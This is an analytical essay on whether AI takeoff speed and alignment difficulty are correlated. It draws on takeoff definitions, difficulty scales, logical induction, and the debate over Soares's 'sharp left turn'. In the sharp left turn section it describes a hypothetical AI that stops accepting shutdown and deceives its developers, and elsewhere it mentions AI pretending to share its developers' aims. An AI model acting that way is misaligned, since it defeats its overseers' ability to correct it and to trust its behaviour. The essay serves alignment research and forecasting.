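# AI takeoff speed and alignment difficulty: are they independent?

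## What takeoff speed and alignment difficulty mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human-level ability to AI with far greater ability. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even after it becomes more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows how fast takeoff will be or how hard alignment will be, and most estimates of the danger from advanced AI depend on guesses about both.

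The chance of getting both a fast takeoff and hard alignment depends partly on whether the two are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. The chance of both is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if they never do. People who argue about this often mean different things by "fast", "hard" and even "independent", so this section starts by defining those terms.

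### How fast, how soon, and whether in a jump

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, defined takeoff speed by the time between the first near-human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, while a slow one takes years or decades. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until takeoff begins. Someone could expect human-level AI in three years followed by a decade-long takeoff, or in forty years followed by a week-long one.

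In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra traces the classic definition of takeoff to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks) to superintelligence, and Cotra calls both terms slippery. Because these end points are hard to pin down, forecasters have looked for things they could in principle count.

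Tom Davidson, who built one of the main quantitative models of takeoff, measures takeoff speed as the time between when AI could perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and when it could perform all of them. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain how the model works. An AI system's capability depends on "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A more capable system can automate more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research, and both of these raise effective compute further.

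Others define takeoff speed by economic output. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would have the world economy growing faster than it ever has. Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this measure works only if someone can put a dollar value on whatever AI systems build for their own purposes, possibly after humanity has gone.

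Cotra prefers to ask how much physical technology would advance each year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace, once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries and spacecraft hardly improve. Centuries' worth of technological progress then happens in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories to make the chips, so it runs more slowly and outsiders can see it much earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

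These measures can give different takeoff speeds for the same future. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI ability advances rapidly over months in which output and materials science change little. The slides distinguish these as capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. The speed of capabilities takeoff matters more for alignment, because the difficulty begins when systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, whether or not the economy has changed.

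A takeoff can be extremely fast without a discontinuity, which is a sudden rise in capability out of line with the earlier trend. Something that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, but anyone who had measured it from the start could have predicted that growth. Cotra describes AI ability in the fast scenario as growing rapidly but smoothly.

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), AI governance researcher Sammy Martin gives the practical reason to distinguish a very fast continuous takeoff from a jump. The two might look almost the same to the outside world, but they would be quite different inside the laboratories, because in a continuous takeoff developers could still use each generation of AI to oversee the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar case for preferring continuity even when takeoff is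 fairly fast. An argument from "takeoff will be fast" to "present methods will suddenly fail" is therefore missing a step, because a fast takeoff need not involve a jump. Whether a jump makes alignment harder is a separate question.

### How hard alignment might be

Martin defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to bring an AI system's behaviour and objectives into line with human values, well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned systems. "Well enough" could mean that a method must keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or only that it must work for AI just powerful enough to reduce the overall risk, for instance by doing alignment research itself. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether alignment is "hard", because they apply different standards. Martin cites the alignment researcher Jan Leike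 and his colleagues for the view that nobody knows a method that scales indefinitely, and that nobody needs one if AI can take over the research.

In a 2022 post on AI governance, David Manheim roughly divides alignment difficulty into three cases, which he treats as points along a spectrum that is independent of takeoff speed and timing. The easiest is alignment by default, where ordinary training produces systems whose goals are close enough to human values without special effort. The middle case is prosaic alignment, where some systems will go wrong if developers are careless, but extensions of present training and testing methods are enough, without a new theory of intelligence. In the hardest case, only provable alignment is enough. Nobody can currently achieve it, and almost every attempt until someone can is dangerous.

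Martin divides that spectrum into ten levels, according to which techniques would be sufficient. At levels 1 to 3, training on the system's behavior is enough, with feedback from people or other AI models. Levels 4 to 7 cover systems that may only pretend to behave well, so overseers need AI assistance, tools for inspecting a system's internal workings, and eventually contained experiments on dangerous systems. From level 8 up, developers must have the right theory in advance, abandon deep learning, or accept that alignment is impossible.

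Researchers can't use this scale to find out whether sudden jumps in AI generality go together with alignment difficulty, because the scale ties its top end to such a jump by definition. Martin places a "sharp left turn" between levels 7 and 8, using Nate Soares's term for a point at which AI suddenly gains so much generality that earlier alignment methods stop working.

The best-known scale comes from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, and Martin's elaborates on it. Olah's scale has five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is an unsolved problem in computer science, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger writes that alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers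 only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect. But he thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because current models have mostly presented the easy versions of the problems that worried him. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to estimate the labour behind each label. Steam engine safety took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. Alignment has so far had between 3,600 and 27,000. These are loose figures, mostly from asking language models for estimates, and the models disagreed by large factors. Mathematicians have put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, fewer than steam engine safety took, but that doesn't make it an easier problem. It seems to need a new idea, which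 a government can't commission as it did the Apollo programme.

"Hard" therefore covers both the amount of work and the kind. People also confuse it with having a tight deadline, which is separate. Packing up a house might take forty hours of work whether the van comes in two weeks or tomorrow morning. The deadline and the number of friends helping both affect how hard it is to be ready on time, but extra friends can't solve a different kind of problem, such as a piano that won't fit through the door.

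Intrinsic difficulty, like the forty hours and the piano, is how much work alignment needs, and of what kind, however much time there is. Where it can be expressed as a quantity of research labour, it is the labour requirement. Practical difficulty, like being ready for the van, is how hard it is to finish with the time and labour available. Available labour means the alignment research that people and AI systems do before AI reaches a dangerous level. A faster takeoff shortens the time for that research and so, other things equal, raises practical difficulty. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether takeoff speed also gives us any information about intrinsic difficulty.

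### The exchange under Manheim's post

Manheim wrote his post to defend AI governance, not to settle that question. He was responding to the suggestion that a fast takeoff would leave governance no time to act, and he understood governance broadly enough to include norms and institutions as well as policy. He separated the time until takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff, and argued that governance has useful work to do wherever the world falls on each. Faster takeoff and harder alignment both shift that work to the period before AGI, so for his purposes the two are nearly one dimension. A footnote even pairs slow takeoff with relatively easy alignment, and fast takeoff with hard alignment. But the pairing rests on the precautions they call for, and doesn't show that a fast takeoff is evidence of hard alignment or the reverse.

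A commenter replied that the claim that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are "orthogonal" was tricky to think through but still false. It is tricky because the truth about both is probably already fixed, so there aren't really alternative outcomes, only logical uncertainty of the kind one has about a distant digit of pi. The commenter gave two reasons to expect a correlation. The practical reason was that a faster takeoff leaves less time before unaligned competitors become a problem. The other reason, about intrinsic difficulty, was that pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky expect prosaic methods to break at a sudden jump in capability, so the more gradual the progress one expects, the more one should trust those methods.

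Manheim answered that this combined two things he had wanted to keep separate: how hard alignment is and how long people have to solve it. He agreed that together they determine whether the work gets finished in time, but said that they are distinct and that neither relates directly to takeoff speed.

He also disputed the commenter's first claim, that earlier AGI means a faster takeoff, with two scenarios. In the first, rapid progress brings human-level AI and frees people from almost all work. Deep learning then stalls, and a long lull follows until someone finds a different route to AGI. The takeoff from there could be slow or fast. In the second, rising costs slow progress nearly to a halt before AGI arrives, and self-improvement after that could be almost immediate or extremely slow.

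The scenarios do show that timelines don't determine takeoff speed, but they don't address the commenter's main point, which was the relation between speed and difficulty. The fact that speed and difficulty are distinct concepts doesn't settle that question either. Height and weight are distinct, but learning that a stranger is very tall should still raise your estimate of their weight. "Orthogonal" can mean that two things can be defined and varied separately, or that learning about one shouldn't change what you believe about the other. Manheim had a good case for the first meaning, but the commenter was disputing the second.

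Their definitions also differed. Manheim described takeoff as roughly the time from near-human systems until they reach a capability discontinuity, so even a slow takeoff would end in one. The commenter considered a discontinuity characteristic of fast-takeoff views.

The commenter then conceded that the post was about intrinsic difficulty, but maintained that the correlation still held, though they were unsure how strong it was. They allowed that someone could believe in a jump and still trust prosaic methods if AI became good enough to help with alignment research before the jump. Manheim wasn't sure he agreed even with that, and the exchange ended there.

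### Why sooner and faster get tangled

The relation between timelines and takeoff speed needs more care than either of them gave it, because people often argue from one as though it were the other. The commenter reasoned that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must expect fast progress towards it, and that this fast progress should continue through takeoff. Cotra likewise thinks that a slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines.

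Christiano, by contrast, had argued that a slow takeoff means AI has more impact, sooner. If takeoff is slow, AI somewhat short of human level is already useful enough to transform the world, including by speeding up research, which brings later milestones closer. In their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future.

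How timelines relate to takeoff speed depends largely on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster assumes superintelligence arrives in 2040, an eight-year takeoff has to begin in 2032, while a six-month one can begin as late as 2039, so the slower takeoff goes with the shorter timeline. If the forecaster instead starts from today's technology and varies the general pace of progress, a faster pace brings milestones closer both to the present and to each other, so shorter timelines go with faster takeoff. Definitions also vary. Cotra notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would on a stricter definition. Evidence that AI will arrive soon is therefore poor evidence about takeoff speed, and an argument that alignment is hard because AI is close concerns timelines and practical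 difficulty.

Setting aside timelines and deadlines, the question is whether takeoff speed is evidence of how intrinsically hard alignment is. It could be evidence in either direction. On the fast–hard view, evidence for a fast takeoff is also evidence that alignment is intrinsically hard, whereas on the slow–hard view, evidence for a slow takeoff is.

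## How two fixed facts can be correlated in a forecast

Correlation normally describes many cases. We can check the link between height and weight by measuring a few hundred people, but we can't collect a sample of takeoffs and see whether the fast ones came with harder alignment problems. If the facts about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are already fixed, as the commenter under Manheim's post thought, it isn't obvious which cases a correlation between them would describe.

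### Uncertainty about things that are already settled

Mathematicians face the same puzzle whenever one theorem makes them more confident of another. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. The conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Zhang's theorem had always been true, and the conjecture has always been either true or false, yet learning one fixed fact seemed to be evidence about the other.

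This is the logical uncertainty the commenter had in mind. Garrabrant and colleagues explain it with a computer whose program you know but whose output you haven't seen. If the output depends on a coin toss in another room, you can't work it out by thinking. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you could calculate the answer yourself without observing anything new. Until you do, 50% is a sensible estimate.

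Suppose two computers in different rooms both work out whether that digit is even. You would give each a 50% chance of displaying "even", and you would also give a 50% chance that both do, because once you saw one screen you would know what was on the other. If the second computer works on the next digit instead, the chance of two "evens" is 25%. The digits are fixed in both cases, and whether the two answers are correlated depends on whether learning one would change your estimate of the other.

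Standard probability theory doesn't handle this well, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what they know. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. A theorem prover slowly proves statements and publishes the results, while traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, look for mispriced shares. The reasoner's beliefs pass the test if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

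Traders can correct prices without knowing what is true. If a share in a statement and a share in its negation together cost 60 cents, a trader can buy both and be guaranteed a dollar. If two kinds of statement keep turning out true together and the market prices them as unrelated, a trader can profit by buying shares in the claim that both are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists whose prices traders cannot keep exploiting. They also prove that any such prices approach 10% for the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, as long as no quick method can predict those digits.

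This also answers the commenter's puzzle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes a market that tracks "worlds", each of which labels statements true or false in a way consistent with what the prover has shown so far. Many of these worlds are impossible, but nobody has shown that yet. A correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is a correlation across worlds in this sense, the combinations that a forecaster can't yet rule out.

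It also means that some questions make sense only while the relevant facts are unknown. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly logical answer has been that everything would follow, because a contradiction implies everything. If a fast takeoff is inevitable, "how hard would alignment be if takeoff were slow?" is the same kind of question. It is reasonable to ask now, but Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no guarantee that their method gives reasonable answers to such questions once the matter is settled.

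The method also doesn't produce a number for takeoff and alignment. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical. It runs extremely slowly, nobody can direct it at a particular question, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. The last limit is especially serious for a one-off question, because a trader can make only a limited amount of money from one bad price. A reasoner could therefore give "alignment is hard" an absurd probability for years and still pass the test.

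The statements also have to be definite. They needn't be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same market could handle the bits in a webcam image. But "alignment is hard" is much vaguer than that. Even after a takeoff that went well, people could disagree about whether alignment had been easy or developers had been lucky. Logical induction gives good grounds for assigning probabilities to fixed facts and letting one depend on another, but forecasters still have to use judgement to choose the probabilities.

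### Independence as a starting guess

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the usual starting point for such judgements, which is to multiply the probabilities of two claims if you know nothing about how they are related. For example, a random number x up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the chance that x and x+2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)². Nobody has proved this estimate, but the corrections that mathematicians know of raise it by only about 30%.

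The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x+1, but it fails completely there. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so they are never both prime after 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that nothing in the original estimate indicates this problem. The estimate accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection.

Manheim's claim that alignment difficulty is independent of takeoff speed is reasonable as a starting guess. The commenter replied, in effect, that Manheim had missed a connection, because the same facts about intelligence affect both.

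### Two theories of intelligence

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% credence to each of two theories. In the first, general intelligence depends on one core insight, and an AI system that acquires it will improve quickly at almost everything. In the second, intelligence has many separate parts, and developers have to get each of them right. The forecaster thinks a fast takeoff and hard alignment are each 80% likely if the first theory is true. If the second is true, a fast takeoff is 20% likely and hard alignment is 40% likely. The forecaster treats speed and difficulty as independent within each theory. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

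Averaged over the two theories, the probability of a fast takeoff is 50% and the probability of hard alignment is 60%. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, if there is one core insight, and 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, if there are many separate parts. The average of these is 36%, so the 30% found by multiplying the two overall probabilities is too low.

| | Hard alignment | Easier alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
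| Fast takeoff | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Slow takeoff | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

If the forecaster learns that takeoff will be fast, the chance of hard alignment rises from 60% to 72% (36 out of 50). If they learn that it will be slow, the chance falls to 48% (24 out of 50). This can happen even if speed has no effect on difficulty. A fast takeoff is four times as likely if there is one core insight, so learning that takeoff will be fast raises the forecaster's credence in that theory from 50% to 80%, and hard alignment is more likely if the theory is true.

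Once the forecaster knows which theory is true, the correlation disappears. If there is one core insight, alignment is 80% likely to be hard whether takeoff is fast or slow. More generally, the gap between the correct figure and the one from multiplying the totals is

p(1 − p) × (difference in the chance of a fast takeoff) × (difference in the chance of hard alignment),

where p is the credence in one core insight and both differences are between the two theories. Here that is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4, or six percentage points. For a forecaster who is already 90% sure that there is one core insight, the gap is only about two points.

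People can therefore agree on what each theory implies and still disagree about the correlation. Someone who is nearly certain how intelligence works should treat speed and difficulty as almost independent, whichever theory they favour, but someone torn between the theories should not. The correlation can also be negative. If hard alignment were 40% likely with one core insight and 80% likely with many separate parts, the chance of both fast takeoff and hard alignment would be 24%, and a fast takeoff would be evidence against hard alignment.

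Nuclear engineers meet the same effect when they estimate the risk of an accident. For example, a plant might have two valves of the same design, and nobody knows whether the design fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand. Both rates seem equally likely, and neither valve affects the other. The chance that both fail is about 0.5%, because if one valve has the higher failure rate, so does the other. Squaring the average failure rate of about 5% gives only 0.26%, roughly half the correct figure. EPRI, the American electric power industry's research institute, calls this effect "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its guidance.

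The weakest part of the two-theory example is the assumption that speed and difficulty are independent within each theory. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, an essay on causal models, explains that such a model should include every connection its author believes in, so that the remaining uncertainty is uncorrelated as far as the author knows. For example, a forecaster might think that even if there is one core insight, AI systems could acquire it gradually or suddenly, and that this would affect both speed and difficulty. The forecaster would then have to add that connection to the model.

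A forecaster who trusts neither theory can still calculate bounds on the chance of both fast takeoff and hard alignment. Tucker, Ginzburg and Oberkampf helped write a report for engineers that covers this approach to assessing risk when little is known about how variables depend on each other. With a 50% chance of fast takeoff and a 60% chance of hard alignment, the chance of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. That range is too wide to be much use, so the estimate depends mostly on the theories.

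### How much is really fixed

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty plausibly depend in part on necessary facts. How much faster AI improves when research doubles depends partly on how many good ideas remain and how hard they are to find. How a neural network behaves in situations unlike its training is the result of a calculation, given its design, training data and random seed. The result is settled, like a distant digit of pi, but takes too much work to calculate in advance.

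Mathematical proof may settle some questions about how hard alignment is. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute is looking for formal guarantees and impossibility results about methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. If someone proved that no method of a certain kind could work, that would have been true all along. Likewise, P versus NP already has a fixed answer, though Quanta Magazine (2023) describes the problem as unresolved after decades of effort.

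Other influences are contingent. A government could ban large training runs or pay for them. Investors could lose interest. Researchers might discover a more efficient training method before or after they have good tools for inspecting a network. Physics may determine these events too, but people can still give odds for them, as they do for coin tosses.

Contingent events most obviously affect takeoff speed, which depends on how much money and computing power developers have. But they also affect intrinsic difficulty, because some kinds of AI are harder to align than others. How hard a particular design would be to align may be a fixed fact, but which design developers build first depends on contingent events. The claim that difficulty is necessary is therefore much stronger for a given kind of system than for whichever system developers end up building.

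The order of discoveries can be a common cause of takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Suppose that one possible design would improve suddenly and be hard to control, while another would improve gradually and be easier to control. Even someone who had the true theory of intelligence and understood both designs perfectly should expect fast takeoff and hard alignment to go together if they couldn't predict which design developers would find first.

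Chance and ignorance are often mixed like this. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) discusses how engineers should handle the two together. The wind on a building is random, for instance, but engineers estimate how random it is from historical records. So, as Li and colleagues point out, even the engineers' model of chance depends on how much they know. Takeoff forecasters have a harder problem because they have no earlier takeoffs to draw on.

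### Finding that takeoff is slow and making it slow

In the two-theory example, learning that takeoff will be slow lowers the chance of hard alignment from 60% to 48%. Governments would not get this reduction by agreeing to limit computing power so strictly that takeoff is slow whichever theory is true. A slow takeoff would then be no evidence for the many-separate-parts theory, so the chance that alignment is intrinsically hard would stay at 60%.

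Slowing takeoff can still be very valuable, because giving people more time reduces practical difficulty. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* suggests that very short timelines might call for a moratorium to "buy time" for more robust alignment techniques, even if alignment is only moderately difficult. Slowing takeoff would change intrinsic difficulty only if it also changed what developers built, for instance by ruling out a design that was especially hard to align.

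*Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, speculates that when two things are correlated, usually neither causes the other. In a large network of causes, two things can be connected by many indirect routes, most of which don't let anyone change one by changing the other. Speed and intrinsic difficulty may be connected only through facts about intelligence, which no policy can alter.

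Even if nobody deliberately slows takeoff, the reason it looks slow affects what a forecaster should infer about intrinsic difficulty. News that a chip factory takes five years to build makes a fast takeoff less likely under both the theory of one core insight and the theory of many separate parts. If it lowers the chance by the same proportion under each, it favours neither theory and leaves the estimate of intrinsic difficulty unchanged. News that AI systems need a separate breakthrough for each new skill supports the theory of many separate parts, so it can change that estimate. A fast takeoff despite a serious attempt to slow it could be stronger evidence for one core insight than a fast takeoff that nobody had resisted.

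A pause might also be evidence about how difficult alignment is. If developers paused because their alignment methods were failing, outsiders should raise their estimate of the difficulty. But the evidence would be the developers' reason for pausing, so a pause forced by a power shortage would give outsiders no reason to raise it.

### When the difficulty is fixed but unknown

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes a simple way to quantify this distinction. Its examples include building superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, each problem has a fixed threshold, D. The problem is completely solved once the effort put into it reaches D, and any less effort achieves nothing. Nobody knows what D is, often not even to the nearest factor of ten.

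For problems like this, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort within a plausible range as equally likely to bring success. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time people have put in z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs between 10,000 and 10 million person-years of work, with each factor of ten equally likely. The chance that 100,000 person-years will be enough is then one in three. If a slower takeoff allows 200,000, the chance rises to about 43%, even though the estimate of how much work alignment needs hasn't changed.

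Failure does change the estimate of D. At the start there is a one-in-three chance that alignment needs more than a million person-years. If people put in 100,000 without success, they can rule out everything below that, and the chance rises to one in two even though the problem hasn't become any harder.

The model assumes that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this and suggests separately estimating the chance that a problem is impossible. If that chance was initially 20%, then 100,000 person-years of work without a solution would raise it to about 27%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that progress on some problems doesn't follow this pattern at all. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for instance, takes work roughly in proportion to the pile's size.

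A more serious problem for alignment is that people can update on failure only if they can tell it from success. An AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims could make them think they had reached D when they hadn't. They would then stop too early and miss the evidence that the problem was harder than they thought.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who can keep trying one approach or look for another, without knowing how hard the problem is. If it is hard, even the approaches that can work take longer to succeed. A lack of progress may therefore mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and these call for different responses. If one way of training AI systems to be honest keeps failing, researchers could reasonably switch to another, but they should also expect somewhat less from the new one than they did before, because the problem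 itself may be hard.

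## Whether a sudden jump in capability makes alignment harder

The two-theory example assumed that a single core insight behind general intelligence would make both a fast takeoff and hard alignment more likely. Nate Soares (2022) makes the best-known argument for that assumption in *A central AI alignment problem*, the post about the "sharp left turn". His argument is about sudden jumps in capability rather than speed. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

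### The sharp left turn, step by step

Soares expects that at some point one team's AI will start to perform well far outside the conditions of its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares thinks the AI could also redesign itself over and over, but he doesn't think the jump requires this, because humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

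Soares next argues that the system's abilities carry over to the new conditions but its intended aims don't. He thinks training on almost any difficult task pushes a system towards the same general skills for thinking accurately and getting things done, because those skills have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. He compares this to sliding into a well. But a system can use those skills to pursue almost any goal. The goal is a "free parameter", and no similar well pulls it towards what the developers intended.

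Greater ability may also undo good behaviour that the system already has. For example, a system that had learned to accept being shut down might realise that it can't achieve much once it is off. Soares expects this kind of reasoning to override the trained habit.

He illustrates the argument with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as well as any others. OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. The training that stopped it from wishfully deciding that bad situations are unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts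 deceiving the company whenever that is useful.

OpenMind gets no warning, because every test it ran before the jump went well. It also never had a system general enough for the methods to start failing but too weak to do serious harm.

Soares admits this makes his theory inconvenient to test. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions won't reassure him, and he expects many people who are sceptical now to stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a jump, though he can only hope to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. If his theory and a more optimistic one both predict good behaviour before the jump, then seeing that behaviour does little to show which is right, and Soares needs other evidence that the jump is coming.

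### What the jump itself adds

In a follow-up post, Soares separates three claims: that a system will jump to general ability, that its alignment won't generalise as well as its abilities, and that becoming general will probably break much of the alignment it already had. Only the first claim is about a jump. If a system's level of ability doesn't determine its goals, that is true whether the system becomes general over ten years or overnight.

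A sudden jump removes the chance to notice a problem and try again. With gradual progress, OpenMind might see a slightly more general system begin to resist removal from its games, and could test other methods on it while it was still harmless. If capability jumps instead, the company has to find a method that works on dangerous systems when it has only harmless ones to study.

More time wouldn't fix this. If OpenMind spent thirty years on its tame systems before building the one that jumps, it would still have no systems of intermediate capability. The jump means that alignment depends on getting the theory right beforehand instead of on trial and error, so it raises intrinsic difficulty as well as practical difficulty.

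That fits what Soares says about his own pessimism. He says it is "flatly false" that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He thinks alignment is a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made trickier because people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general AI. He also calls trying to get provable safety guarantees silly, so his view doesn't match the hardest case on Manheim's spectrum, where only provable alignment is enough.

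A fast takeoff without a jump would still produce intermediate systems. The problem would be learning from them quickly enough, which depends on labour and calendar time. The sharp left turn therefore connects the intrinsic difficulty of alignment with takeoff speed only to the extent that fast takeoffs tend to involve jumps.

### One analogy for two conclusions

Soares takes his main evidence for both the jump in capability and the lost aims from human evolution. Natural selection worked continuously on our ancestors, yet one species ended up far ahead of the rest. With machines, humans fly faster and higher and carry more cargo than any other animal. The same process selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness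 well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the evidence for jumps. Christiano's essay, which they were discussing, had argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them for usefulness. A trait that isn't being optimised can change abruptly even while the traits under selection change smoothly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily.

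Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still evidence about which minds are possible. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough. AI developers could come across a similar change. He accepted that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, tends to cover a wide range of shallow skills first. But he didn't think this meant that developers would never reach deeper generality, or would reach it only after shallow skills had transformed the economy.

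Evolution shows that a jump of this sort can happen, but it is much weaker evidence that one will happen in AI, because it is a single case and, as Christiano pointed out, evolution was selecting for something else.

Christiano's objection doesn't affect the other conclusion, however. Although evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, it *was* selecting for genetic fitness, and it still produced creatures with different goals, such as humans who use condoms. Someone could agree with Christiano that AI will improve smoothly and still worry that an AI's goals will differ from what it was trained for.

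The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes a different part of the analogy, the claim that humans ended up not caring about genetic fitness. Most people still want children, and many want their own rather than a genetically superior father's from a sperm bank. People may therefore care about something quite close to genetic fitness, even if they wouldn't call it that. If so, evolution's "training" generalised better than Soares suggests. The jump in human ability is just as striking as before, so the analogy can be wrong about either aims or jumps and still be right about the other.

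Drawing conclusions about both jumps and aims from evolution isn't a mistake in itself. A forecaster who finds that evolution misled us about jumps has some reason to doubt it as a guide to aims too. Uncertainty about whether evolution is a good guide to AI therefore creates a real correlation between the two conclusions, as uncertainty about a shared design did for the two valves.

A forecaster should count the same evidence only once. Suppose that evidence from human evolution raises a forecaster's credence in one core insight from 50% to 80%. With the made-up figures from the two-theory example, the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 50% to 68%, and the chance of hard alignment from 60% to 72%. The 72% already includes the evidence from evolution, so the forecaster should not raise it again on the grounds that a fast takeoff is a sign of hard alignment and has become more likely. Only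 separate evidence of a fast takeoff, such as a measured acceleration in AI progress, could justify raising it further.

Soares's well would cause both sudden jumps in capability and the loss of intended goals, and it could exist even if evolution were a poor guide to AI. If general skills have a simple structure and goals don't, a system could acquire the skills quickly and lose the intended goals. But Soares offers little evidence for the well apart from evolution, and he says he is "flatly summarizing" his view of the sharp left turn instead of arguing for it.

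### How far AI training resembles evolution

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Genes set up a brain that learns during its lifetime, but they don't contain what it learns. For most of our ancestors' history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the individual died. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, each generation could build on the one before, and ability rose sharply without much change in the brain.

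AI developers have no such backlog to release. Training directly adjusts the network that will do the work, and a new model learns from an enormous amount of human writing from the start. Pope similarly argued that when condoms appeared, evolution couldn't correct what people had learned to want, whereas developers can watch for an unwanted behaviour and train against it.

Soares had already listed the cultural explanation in 2022 among the replies he usually hears. He chose not to argue the point, and wrote that failing to believe in a hard problem is one sure way to avoid tackling it. That doesn't answer Pope, because if culture explains the jump, a small change to a brain may have done much less than Yudkowsky inferred.

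Pope still thought that a fast takeoff was possible if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. But he thought the risks of this kind of takeoff would be manageable, partly because existing alignment techniques had kept working through earlier improvements in AI. If he is right, a fast takeoff would be only weak evidence that alignment is hard.

In a reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read this part of Pope's essay as mostly an argument that alignment is easy. Pope objected that his claims were narrower. Mowshowitz apologised for misreading one of them but asked why it mattered that techniques "already generalize" if Pope wasn't claiming that they would probably continue to. The question is fair, because if a technique keeps working through ten small improvements, that is some evidence that it will work after the eleventh, but much weaker evidence that it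 will work after a jump.

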